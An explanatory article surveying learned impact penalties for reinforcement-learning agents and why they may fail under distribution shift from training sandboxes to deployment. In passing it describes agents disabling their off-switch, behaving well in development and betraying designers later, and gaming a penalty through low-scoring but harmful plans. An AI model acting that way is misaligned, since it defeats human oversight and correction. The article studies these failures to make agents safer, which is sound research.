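# Learned impact penalties and distribution shift between training sandboxes and deployment

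## Impact penalties and how an agent learns them

An impact penalty is a term in an agent's objective that discourages side effects, meaning changes to the agent's surroundings that its task did not call for. The designer subtracts the penalty from the agent's task reward, and the penalty grows with the distance between the state the agent produces and a reference state called the baseline. Researchers developed these penalties, mostly from 2016 onward, so that designers would not have to list everything an agent should leave alone. Most of the penalties depend on quantities that nobody knows in advance, so the agent has to learn these quantities from experience.

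### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *state* is a description of the environment at one moment, such as where a robot stands and whether a nearby vase is whole. An *action* is something the agent can do. After each action, the environment enters a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a number the designer chose to express the task. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions.

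The *value function* of a policy gives the total future reward an agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows that policy. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, gives the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. An agent usually starts without knowing these functions and estimates them from the transitions it observes. Q-learning, the standard procedure, slightly adjusts the estimate of $Q$ after every step.

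### From the vase to a general formula

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example that most later work repeats. A robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because a reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot can also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things in the room, and listing them all may not be feasible.

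Amodei and colleagues suggested that a designer could define a general penalty on "change to the environment", or that an agent could learn such a penalty by training on many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot both need to avoid knocking over furniture. Most later methods fall between the two, with the designer fixing the formula and the agent learning the numbers that go into it.

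The general formula comes from a team at DeepMind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at time $t$ as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent has produced, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the deviation between the two, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how much deviation matters. Unlike a hard constraint, a penalty allows effects the task requires. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking them. The gain from walking through a vase instead of around it is too small to outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

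The agent's behavior then depends on the coefficient $\beta$, which early experiments set using information that a deployed agent would lack. Krakovna and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden performance measure, which represented the designer's true preferences. Such a measure is easy to write for a toy world with one vase. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the coefficient while the agent runs, using conformal methods (statistical techniques that bound error rates from a finite sample) to obtain guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

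### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It works when the agent is the only source of change, but if the world also changes by itself, this baseline gives the agent a reason to stop those changes. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant in which a dish travels towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached, so under two of the three deviation measures tested, the agent took the dish off the belt. Researchers call this behaviour *interference*.

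An *inaction* baseline avoids the problem by comparing the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting it happen. But suppose the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt that will carry it over the edge. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so once the agent has collected its reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. This is known as *offsetting*.

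*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) removed that incentive with the *stepwise inaction* baseline. At every step, it compares the result of the agent's action with the result of doing nothing for that one step. The agent incurs the penalty for an effect once, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue later. However, a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it shatters, the baseline also includes the broken vase. The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, in which a model predicts what would follow if the agent did nothing further, once from the state after the action and once from the baseline. The penalty then compares the two predicted futures.

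Even with rollouts, an agent may have no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, described an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommended going back to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, which gives the agent that incentive.

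So some offsetting is desirable. In their review of the field, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) distinguished effects that are only a means to the task from effects that are the point of the task. The agent should undo the first kind, such as the open door, but not the second, such as the rescued vase. They concluded that no existing baseline separates the two.

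Doing nothing can also be harmful. A driverless car that does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in their 2018 paper that if impact is measured against that crash, the car gets no penalty for spilling coffee inside it. Lindner and colleagues consider finding a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control an open problem.

Whichever baseline a designer picks, the agent needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. The 2018 experiments used a perfect model of the environment to predict this. In the 2020 experiments, the agent estimated it from the times it had tried doing nothing, and assumed that the state would stay the same wherever it had not tried. That assumption is reasonable unless something in the environment moves on its own, such as a conveyor belt.

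### Three measures of deviation

If a penalty measures deviation by how hard it is to return to the baseline state, any irreversible act brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has already broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking more. Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and future tasks avoid this problem by measuring how much the agent's options have changed.

**Relative reachability.** Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It equals the expected value of $\gamma_r^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps an optimal policy needs to get from $x$ to $y$ and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is simply the probability of ever getting there. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states:

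$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x),\ 0\big)$$

The stepwise version replaces each reachability with an average along the inaction rollout,

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s^{(k)}; x)$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the state that follows from $s$ after $k$ steps of doing nothing. The deviation is then the average over $x$ of $\max(RV_x(s'_t) - RV_x(s_t), 0)$.

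The agent has to learn the table of reachabilities. In the 2018 experiments, the table initially listed every state as unreachable from every other, and the agent filled in paths as it travelled them. The share of its actions chosen at random fell from 100% to zero over 9,000 episodes. The penalty was active throughout, but its accuracy depended on how much of the table the agent had filled in.

**Attainable utility preservation (AUP).** Turner and colleagues replaced reachability with the ability to earn reward on other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random, and the agent's reward becomes

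$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing and $\lambda$ plays the part of $\beta$. The denominator keeps the penalty on a steady scale (it requires auxiliary rewards that are positive). The absolute value means that gains in ability count as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal than it would be once a human had switched it off, and a penalty on losses alone would let that pass.

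The method relies on the assumption that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve others, so that preserving an agent's ability to achieve random goals also preserves its ability to achieve the goal the designer failed to specify. As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to keep an agent from wedging a crate into a corner. This gives the assumption some support, but the test environment was very small.

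Here the agent must learn one Q-function for each auxiliary reward. To train these, Turner and colleagues had the agent act at random for 4,000 episodes, then for 2,000 more with one action in five chosen at random. They also proved that the penalty converges to its correct value, but the proof assumes unlimited exploration and does not bound the penalty's error during learning.

**Future tasks.** The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues turned the penalty into a bonus for staying able to do whatever task comes next:

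$$r_{aux}(s_T, s'_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))}\big]$$

Each future task $i$ asks the agent to reach one goal state, and $F(i)$ is the probability of that task. $N_i(s_T)$ is the number of steps to the goal from the agent's present state, and $N_i(s'_T)$ is the number from the baseline state. $D$ equals 1 when the episode ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. The maximum prevents the agent from raising its bonus by doing better than the baseline, which removes the reason to snatch the sushi. In a deterministic world, the incentives match those of relative reachability.

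The agent again learns value functions, one for every possible goal, as it explores. It can learn them exactly only in tiny worlds, so Krakovna and colleagues also trained a small neural network to estimate the values. In a box-pushing puzzle, the agent caused no side effects with exact values and about 0.5 per episode with the network's estimates, while an agent without the bonus caused two. Training and testing used the same puzzle, so the increase from zero to 0.5 comes entirely from imperfect learning, not from a change of surroundings.

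*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) puts these measures in one notation. Relative reachability and AUP are both weighted sums of differences in value between the actual state and the baseline, and future tasks is a close variant of relative reachability. An agent needs experience to learn any of them because they all use values, which depend on what can still happen and can't be determined by inspecting the present state alone.

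### The warm-up phase

The *warm-up phase* is the period in which the agent gathers the experience its penalty needs. The term comes from Schimpf and Fluri's *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*. They pointed out that all three methods need this phase, that it must take place either in a development environment or in the world, and that each option carries a risk.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) gives the clearest training schedule, for a later version of AUP applied to SafeLife, a large grid game. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and an encoder network trained on its observations learned to compress each one to a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the agent learned the Q-function for that reward. The penalty applied only during the remaining 3.9 million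 steps, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 and the Q-network stayed fixed. The agent therefore trained without the penalty for over a fifth of the steps, and Turner and colleagues wrote that AUP "can still make expensive mistakes during training".

For that reason designers prefer to run the warm-up in a *sandbox*, a training or test environment meant to keep the agent's mistakes from reaching the world. Amodei and colleagues had already recommended exploring in simulation where possible, though they expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary. Using a sandbox introduces *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later. Their cleaning robot might learn on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well, and then use them in an office. A learned impact penalty is a safety check that relies on a trained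 system, and they warned that such checks may fail silently under distribution shift.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can move freely among three cells of a room, and a vase in the room is either intact or broken, so there are six states. The agent can rush past the vase, which breaks it, or walk past carefully. Rushing saves time, which adds 0.4 to the task reward.

Under relative reachability with no discounting, the agent can reach all six states while the vase is intact, since it could break the vase later. After the vase breaks, it can reach only the three states with a broken vase. Doing nothing would have kept all six reachable, so the deviation is $3/6 = 0.5$. With a coefficient of 2, the penalty is 1, which outweighs the 0.4 gained. The agent walks instead, because walking keeps every state reachable and so incurs no penalty.

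The result depends on the agent having filled in its table. At the start, the agent treats every state as unreachable from every other, so any move to a new cell appears to cut it off from the cell it just left. Rushing and walking then both produce a deviation of $1/6$ and a penalty of about 0.33. Because the penalties are equal, rushing is better by the full 0.4, so the agent rushes and breaks the vase.

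Suppose the agent completes its warm-up in a sandbox where a new vase appears one step after the old one breaks. The designers added this to keep long training runs going. The agent learns that it can get from any of the six states to any other, which is true in the sandbox. The deviation for breaking the vase is therefore 0, and so is the penalty. When the agent is then deployed in a room where broken vases stay broken, it rushes because it has learned no penalty for breaking the vase.

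Switching to AUP does not help. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step that begins with the vase intact, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Doing nothing is then worth 10. In the real room, rushing reduces this value to 1, a scaled change of 0.9, so with $\lambda = 2$ the penalty is 1.8. In the sandbox, the vase is missing for only one step, so rushing reduces the value to 9.1. The scaled change is then 0.09 and the penalty is 0.18, which is less than the 0.4 the agent gains by rushing.

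The error is hard to catch because all six states also occur in the sandbox, so nothing in the real room looks new to the agent. The difference is in the transitions between states. Experience in the room may not correct the error. In the 2018 procedure, as Krakovna and colleagues describe it, new observations can add or shorten paths in the reachability table, but nothing removes a path that no longer exists. The Q-network in the SafeLife experiments stayed fixed once the penalty was on. The tabular AUP agent of 2019 would correct its estimates if it kept learning after release, but it would have to break real vases to do so.

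A mismatch in the other direction does less harm. If sandbox vases stayed broken but a caretaker replaced them in the real room, the agent would walk where it could have rushed, and lose 0.4. The dangerous mismatches are those where damage is temporary in the sandbox but permanent in deployment. A designer who could list all of these in advance would have little need for a general penalty.

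## The case that a penalty learned in training carries over

The argument for training a penalty in advance is that harmful side effects vary much less than tasks do. The sandbox in which broken vases reappear is an extreme case. In most training environments, as in most real rooms, broken things stay broken, so an agent that has learned not to knock over furniture in one building has probably learned something useful about the next.

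Amodei and colleagues gave this reason in 2016 when they proposed training an "impact regularizer", their term for an impact penalty, over many tasks. They suggested storing what an agent learns about side effects in separate parameters from what it learns about its task, so that a designer could keep the side-effect parameters and retrain the rest for a new task. Other researchers had already tried something similar by transferring a learned model of an environment's dynamics to new tasks and discarding the old value function. Amodei and colleagues added that once engineers have certified a regularizer as safe on one task, they may find it easier to show that it is safe on others.

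A learned penalty does not have to be exact, either. In the AUP example above, breaking the vase brought a penalty of 1.8 and a gain of 0.4. Estimation errors could remove three quarters of that penalty and the agent would still avoid breaking the vase. The sandbox caused a failure because it removed nine tenths of the penalty. When the penalty exceeds the gain by this much, moderate differences between training and deployment do not change the agent's choice.

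Amodei and colleagues suggested testing the idea by giving an agent the same simple goal in a new random obstacle course every episode, then moving to real environments. They ultimately wanted the learned penalty to transfer to "totally new applications". The experiments below cover new layouts, new goals and slightly altered physics, all in simulation.

### Whitelisting

Alexander Turner, who later led the work on AUP, proposed an early design in *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 blog post he wrote as TurnTrout. A designer would approve a few kinds of change and penalize all others.

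The agent divides what it observes into objects and assigns each object a probability of belonging to each class, such as vase, shards or chair. The designer shows the agent examples of acceptable changes, for instance on video, and the agent records on a whitelist which class turned into which. Afterwards, whenever an action shifts probability between classes in a way that is not on the whitelist, the agent incurs a penalty proportional to the amount shifted. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that an object is a vase and 5% sure that it is a pile of shards. The agent rushes past, and the two probabilities swap. A probability of 0.9 has moved from "vase" to "shards", so the penalty is proportional to 0.9 unless the whitelist includes that change.

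Whitelisting the change from shards to a vase does not whitelist the reverse, so the agent can repair things without gaining permission to break them. Approvals also chain, so if logs may become planks and planks may become a table, logs may become a table.

TurnTrout described the method as "robust, transferable". The whitelist refers to classes of object rather than particular rooms or tasks, so a designer can reuse it wherever the agent can classify what it sees. Forgetting to approve an acceptable change is also fairly harmless, because the agent misses an opportunity but breaks nothing. After deployment, an agent that finds one unapproved change blocking many rewarding plans could ask a human to add it to the list.

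Objects of a kind the agent has never seen are harder to handle. If the classifier has a class for the object but no example showed that class changing, the agent is penalized for any change to it, which is the cautious result the designer wants. If the classifier has no such class, the agent has to use the classes it does have. An agent that classifies a glass sculpture as a vase will be penalized for breaking it just as it would be for breaking a vase. But if it classifies the sculpture as a block of ice and the fragments as crushed ice, it can break the sculpture without penalty under a whitelist that allows ice to be crushed. TurnTrout claimed robustness only where new objects roughly fit the given classes. He also assumed that those classes describe the vast majority of harmful side effects, and that the agent keeps using them. For example, an agent that came to see a tiled floor as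 many separate tiles might no longer count removing a tile as breaking the floor.

One variant replaces the classes with positions in a *latent space*, a learned map on which similar objects should lie close together. The penalty is the distance between the observed change and the nearest approved change. A new object gets a position without a label, but how well the penalty protects it depends on how well the map places it.

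TurnTrout compared an ordinary Q-learning agent with a whitelisting agent in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. The ordinary agent broke over 80 vases, and the whitelisting agent caused no side effects at reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise. The layouts varied, but the simulation supplied the object classes and only added noise to them. The result therefore supports transfer to new arrangements of familiar objects, but it doesn't test whether the agent can recognize unfamiliar ones. The whitelist also misses some harms in every environment. For example, an agent that wipes a hard drive with a magnet incurs no penalty, because the object's class doesn't change.

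### AUP in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a test environment meant to rule out "safety by overfitting", in which a method works only in the few small rooms its designers built. A program generates new levels on demand. Each level is a grid of cells that follow Conway's Game of Life. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. The agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward, so any damage to them is a side effect. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

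Wainwright and Eckersley scored side effects by running each level for another 1,000 steps after the agent had finished, and doing the same with a copy in which the agent had done nothing. They then calculated how far the cells in one version would have to move to match the other. They used this score only for testing, since an agent trained on it would merely have learned to do well on the test.

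SafeLife has billions of states, far too many for the random auxiliary rewards that AUP used in small grid worlds. Turner and colleagues therefore followed the schedule described earlier, training an encoder with a single output and then a value network before applying the penalty. The agent had no information that green cells mattered. Each run used eight levels, and the comparison agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

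| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to the agent without a penalty | AUP's reward, relative to the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |

Turner and colleagues tuned the method only on the task in the top row and used the same settings for the other tasks. The settings carried over, though with uneven results. For the task with spawners, they also trained the encoder and the value network on levels with spawners.

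Surprisingly, a single arbitrary reward is enough to protect green cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns reduces an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so a penalty based on almost any one of them would discourage it. If they are right, the penalty depends on a general feature of SafeLife rather than on any one layout, which is a good reason to expect it to transfer between levels. One result is hard to reconcile with this explanation. More auxiliary rewards meant fewer side effects in the small grid worlds, but AUP did poorly in SafeLife with four or eight. Turner and colleagues had no firm explanation for this.

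Turner and colleagues measured the results in the table on the same levels the agents had trained on, so these figures are weak evidence about unseen levels. A second experiment on the easier building task gives better evidence. They varied the number of training levels from 8 to 16 to 32, then gave the agent a new level every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but for each number of levels, even the worst version of AUP caused fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty. When every episode used a new level, the value network behind the penalty stopped training before the penalty was applied, so the penalty operated on levels the network had never seen. In this condition, an encoder with 16 outputs reduced side effects considerably without reducing reward.

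That is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a learned impact penalty can carry over, although one generator produced all the levels. However, with a single-output encoder, reward fell as the number of levels grew, perhaps because one number cannot represent so many levels and the penalty becomes noisy. The results also depended on which eight levels the generator produced, and they were sensitive to the penalty's coefficient. When Turner and colleagues raised its final value from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

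Wainwright and Eckersley used a much simpler penalty, a fixed amount for every cell that differed from its starting state. The penalty itself was not learned, but the policy trained under it was still tested on a fixed set of 100 levels for each task. In the building task without spawners, a penalty of 1 per cell reduced the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21, while the share of the task completed fell from 0.48 to 0.42. When the agent had to remove red cells near spawners, however, a penalty of 0.5 raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent kept destroying new cells to return the level to its starting state. On levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64% to 6.7% and did not reduce the damage.

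Turner and colleagues included almost the same penalty in their comparison. In two of the three tasks without spawners, it prevented more side effects than AUP did, but the agent earned less reward. Near spawners, the agent trained with this penalty wandered around and usually earned nothing. AUP's learned penalty was therefore most useful where the surroundings changed by themselves, as they do in most places where someone might deploy an agent.

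### A safety critic trained on one task and used on another

AUP's penalty trained on the same kind of task that it later governed. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, tested whether a learned safeguard can move between tasks. Their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), uses a *safety critic*, a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. It does not measure impact. The designer supplies an indicator $\mathcal{I}(s)$ that equals 1 when state $s$ is a failure, such as a robot lying on the ground, and the agent learns to see failures coming:

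$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \mathcal{I}(s) + (1-\mathcal{I}(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ makes distant failures count for less.

The agent first trains where failures are tolerable, for example in a simulator. It favors actions whose predicted risk is just under a threshold $\epsilon$, because these reveal the most about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. On the new task, it samples several possible actions at each step, discards those with a predicted risk above $\epsilon$ and chooses from the rest. If every option is too risky, it takes the least risky one. A further term in the objective trains the policy itself to avoid actions with a high predicted risk.

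Srinivasan and colleagues train a safety critic on one task and use it to limit failures while the agent learns a second. The two tasks must share their states, actions and failure indicator, but the reward, starting states and dynamics may differ. In a navigation task with lava on both sides of a narrow bridge, the agent fell in only 1% of the time while learning. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 meters per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4. An agent with the same preparation but no critic fell about three times as often. A simulated hand that had practiced quarter turns of a cube dropped it less often while learning larger turns than under any competing method, although the unconstrained agent ended up better at the task. The method also worked when the researchers increased the friction on the four-legged robot's feet by 25%.

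Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that the discounted probability of failure stays below $\epsilon$ throughout learning on the new task. The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are exact, that a safe action always exists, and that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent meets later. An unfamiliar environment is likely to break the coverage assumption, and they left such cases to future work. Coverage is also not enough when the dynamics change, since the agent trained with reappearing vases had visited all six states and still had the wrong values.

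The discount factor can also make the critic miss delayed failures. With the default settings, $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a failure that is certain to occur in seven steps has a predicted risk of $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$, so the critic allows the action. This does no harm if the agent can still recover on a later step, but it matters when the action has already made the failure inevitable, as with the vase dropped from a tall building.

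### Constraints learned from several tasks

SQRL's agent has to fail many times before its critic is useful, and someone has to define failure. An agent can avoid both requirements by learning from an expert who already follows the unstated rules. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, gave the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Their method, *inverse constraint learning*, infers constraints from an expert's behavior and the known reward for the task. If the expert passed up an action that would have earned more reward, a constraint probably forbids it.

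A single task is a poor guide to the constraint. An expert who makes toast visits the counter and the toaster but never the refrigerator, so the demonstration fits a rule against opening the refrigerator as well as it fits a rule against breaking plates. The learning procedure tends to select the stricter rule because it maximizes the learner's penalty relative to the expert's, and a learner whose policy is partly random will eventually try everything within reach. Forbidding every state the expert did not visit therefore best separates the learner from the expert. A robot under that constraint could make toast but do little else.

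Demonstrations of other tasks correct this, because every place an expert visits is evidence that going there is allowed. For $K$ tasks, Kim and colleagues look for one constraint $c$ that solves

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\ \max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(e_k, g_k) - J(\pi_k, g_k)\Big], \qquad g_k = r_k - \lambda_k c$$

where $J(\pi, f)$ is the total of $f$ that policy $\pi$ can expect to collect in an episode. For task $k$, $e_k$ is the expert's policy, $\pi_k$ the learner's, $r_k$ the reward and $\lambda_k$ the weight on the constraint, so $g_k$ is the reward that remains after the constraint's penalty. With $K=1$, this is the single-task problem.

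Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the learner had to infer where the walls were from demonstrations by experts heading for ten different goals. After training on one goal, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them did not work either. Training one constraint on all ten sets of demonstrations approximately recovered the maze, and the learner matched the experts in both reward and safety. These results cover only the ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations.

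Kim and colleagues offered two theoretical results for new tasks. The first is that identifying the constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which means 24 even in a world with six states and four actions. The second is a weaker but more practical guarantee that if the training and new tasks come from the same distribution, a constraint learned from enough tasks will be safe on average. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the episode length, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. Both results assume that the dynamics and the true constraint are the same in every task.

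The idea of a constraint shared across tasks goes back at least to *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, which gives the example of a car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is heading. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) questions how far such a constraint transfers. It reports that inverse constraint learning approximates the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided, rather than the set of failure states itself. The backward reachable tube depends on the dynamics.

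Braking distances illustrate the difference. A car traveling at 15 meters per second needs about 16 meters to stop if it can slow by 7 meters per second every second. On ice, where it can slow by only 1, it needs about 112 meters. Expert drivers on dry roads would teach an agent that driving at this speed 20 meters from a wall is acceptable. An agent that relied on the same constraint on ice would hit the wall. The failure to avoid is a collision on both surfaces, but the learned constraint also depends on how well the tires grip a dry road.

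*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* suggests a way to separate them. Researchers would collect demonstrations under many different dynamics, learn a constraint for each, and keep only what all the constraints forbid. In the braking example, the forbidden region would shrink towards the wall itself. The paper leaves this to future work.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) deals with gaps in the demonstrations. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, builds an estimate of each state's safety into the values the agent learns, so that an agent uncertain of its safety can learn to return to safe states. This could help in a new layout, but not when a state that was safe on dry roads is dangerous on ice, because the agent would have no reason to be uncertain.

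### What has to stay the same

All of these designs assume that what counts as harm, and how it comes about, stay the same between training and deployment, an assumption Kim and colleagues state explicitly. Whitelisting depends on its object classes keeping their meaning. AUP requires that damage still reduce the agent's options, and SQRL requires that much the same actions lead to the same failures.

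Transfer can fail because either the physics or the values differ, even if the other stays the same. Moving a chair is harmless in a warehouse but may not be in an operating room, although chairs move the same way in both. On an icy road the harm is the same as on a dry one, but it happens sooner. The experiments mostly varied layouts and goals, and the largest documented change in dynamics was the 25% increase in friction. The evidence for transfer is therefore good when deployment resembles training in both physics and values, as when a robot moves between similar kitchens, but limited otherwise.

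### Objections to impact measures as such

Other objections would apply even to a penalty that carried over perfectly. TurnTrout acknowledged that whitelisting makes an agent "clingy", meaning that it has a reason to prevent unapproved changes even when people cause them. In the extreme, it might put objects into protective storage and then carry on with its task. A commenter on his post replied that a safeguard should at least do no harm when added to a system whose goals are already right, and that whitelisting fails this test. An inaction baseline solves part of the problem by excluding from the penalty what people would have done anyway. But the agent would still be penalized for how people react to its actions.

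The right level of detail for measuring impact is also unclear. Every action moves air molecules and shifts the timing of later events, which can eventually affect who meets whom and which children are born. A measure that counted all of this would rate every action as high-impact. An agent with coarser perception would ignore the molecules, but it might also miss a poisonous gas. Choosing the right level requires some knowledge of what people care about, and a general penalty was meant to avoid needing that knowledge. Defenders can reply that a rough sample of human concerns may be enough and is much easier to supply than a complete account.

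Another commenter on TurnTrout's post doubted that the approach has a long-term role, because some tasks inherently have large side effects. An agent told to make money or win a war would have to know which effects are acceptable, and an agent that understood human values in that much detail would need no separate penalty. TurnTrout answered that designers may be unsure whether an agent has the right values, and that an impact measure, like an off-switch, limits the damage if it does not. This reply is reasonable for moderately capable agents but weaker for very capable ones, which could find plans that score low on the measure and still do great harm.

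A penalty also works only if developers keep using it. Its coefficient sets the balance between caution and performance, and Turner and colleagues warned that where AUP reduces performance, developers may cut corners on safety to stay ahead of competitors.

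## The case that no training environment is enough for first contact with the world

The transfer experiments placed agents in environments much like their training environments. Schimpf and Fluri argue that designers cannot count on this similarity when an agent first acts in the world, so a method for preventing side effects has to work fully from the first step. They published the argument in 2022 during AI Safety Camp, a research program. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, but much of it also applies to weaker agents.

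### Three premises

The first premise is that any useful agent will at some point interact with the world for the first time. Confining an AI to a box, or allowing it only to answer questions, limits its effects on the world but does not eliminate them.

The second premise is that nobody can guarantee an agent is ready for its task without letting it interact with the world. Schimpf and Fluri describe every development environment as a strict subset of the world and expect that agents can learn some skills only by practicing in the world itself. Even if an environment contained enough information to teach the task correctly, the agent might behave well there and betray its designers later.

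The third premise is that simple tasks can have serious side effects. A robot sent to fetch coffee might trample a small child in its way. A classifier that only has to predict whether a convicted person will reoffend can introduce racial and gender bias.

Schimpf and Fluri conclude that the safeguard must be complete before the agent's first contact with the world, because the agent will probably be unprepared and the result could be catastrophic. Engineers usually improve a machine-learning system by correcting faults that appear in use, but this may not work with an agent powerful enough to do irreparable damage.

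The conclusion that the agent will probably not be ready does not follow from the second premise, that readiness cannot be guaranteed. Nobody can guarantee that a newly licensed driver is ready for every road, yet most new drivers manage most roads. The argument is strongest where even a small chance of failure is unacceptable, because there the lack of a guarantee is enough. It is much weaker for a robot vacuum cleaner that might break a vase in its first week.

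In another respect, the second premise understates the problem. A sandbox can contain things that the world does not, such as vases that reappear after they break. An agent trained with such vases has learned something false, whereas training in a subset of the world would only leave gaps in its knowledge.

### The warm-up dilemma

Relative reachability, AUP and future tasks all need a warm-up phase, and Schimpf and Fluri see a problem wherever it takes place. If the agent warms up in a sandbox, distribution shift or model splintering (the breakdown of the features in which the penalty is expressed) may keep the penalty from generalizing. If it warms up in the world, it could cause a catastrophic side effect before the warm-up ends. The agent in the vase example failed in both ways, first when its reachability table was empty and later when the table was wrong.

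Schimpf and Fluri reach the same verdict on relative reachability and future tasks. Both have been tested only in a few small grid worlds, and neither comes with a statement of where it works or which side effects it prevents. They rate AUP more highly, citing the proof that its penalty converges and results from Turner and his co-authors on how to set the penalty's strength so that, under certain conditions, the agent settles on harmless solutions before catastrophic ones. But AUP needs a warm-up, so they do not consider it safe on first contact either.

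Even after a completed warm-up, inaction rollouts would still depend on predictions, and an agent can observe most real systems only in part. Small measurement errors then grow as the prediction runs on, as they do in weather forecasts. Relative reachability and AUP restart the comparison at each step, whereas the future tasks method simulates its baseline from the moment the agent starts, so its errors accumulate for the longest time. Schimpf and Fluri concede that partial observation may matter less for AUP, which should work wherever an agent can learn a value function.

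Schimpf and Fluri also hypothesize that future tasks could fail even after perfect learning. The bonus for each task depends on whichever is farther from the goal, the agent's present state or the baseline. Suppose a second AI would wreck the earth if the first did nothing, and the first AI stops it. In the simulated baseline, the earth is still wrecked and no goal is reachable, so the bonus is zero for every task, whatever the agent does next. Only the unsafe task reward remains. A robot that put out a fire would be in the same position if all its future tasks lay inside the building it had saved. The failure would not show up in a sandbox without such a disaster.

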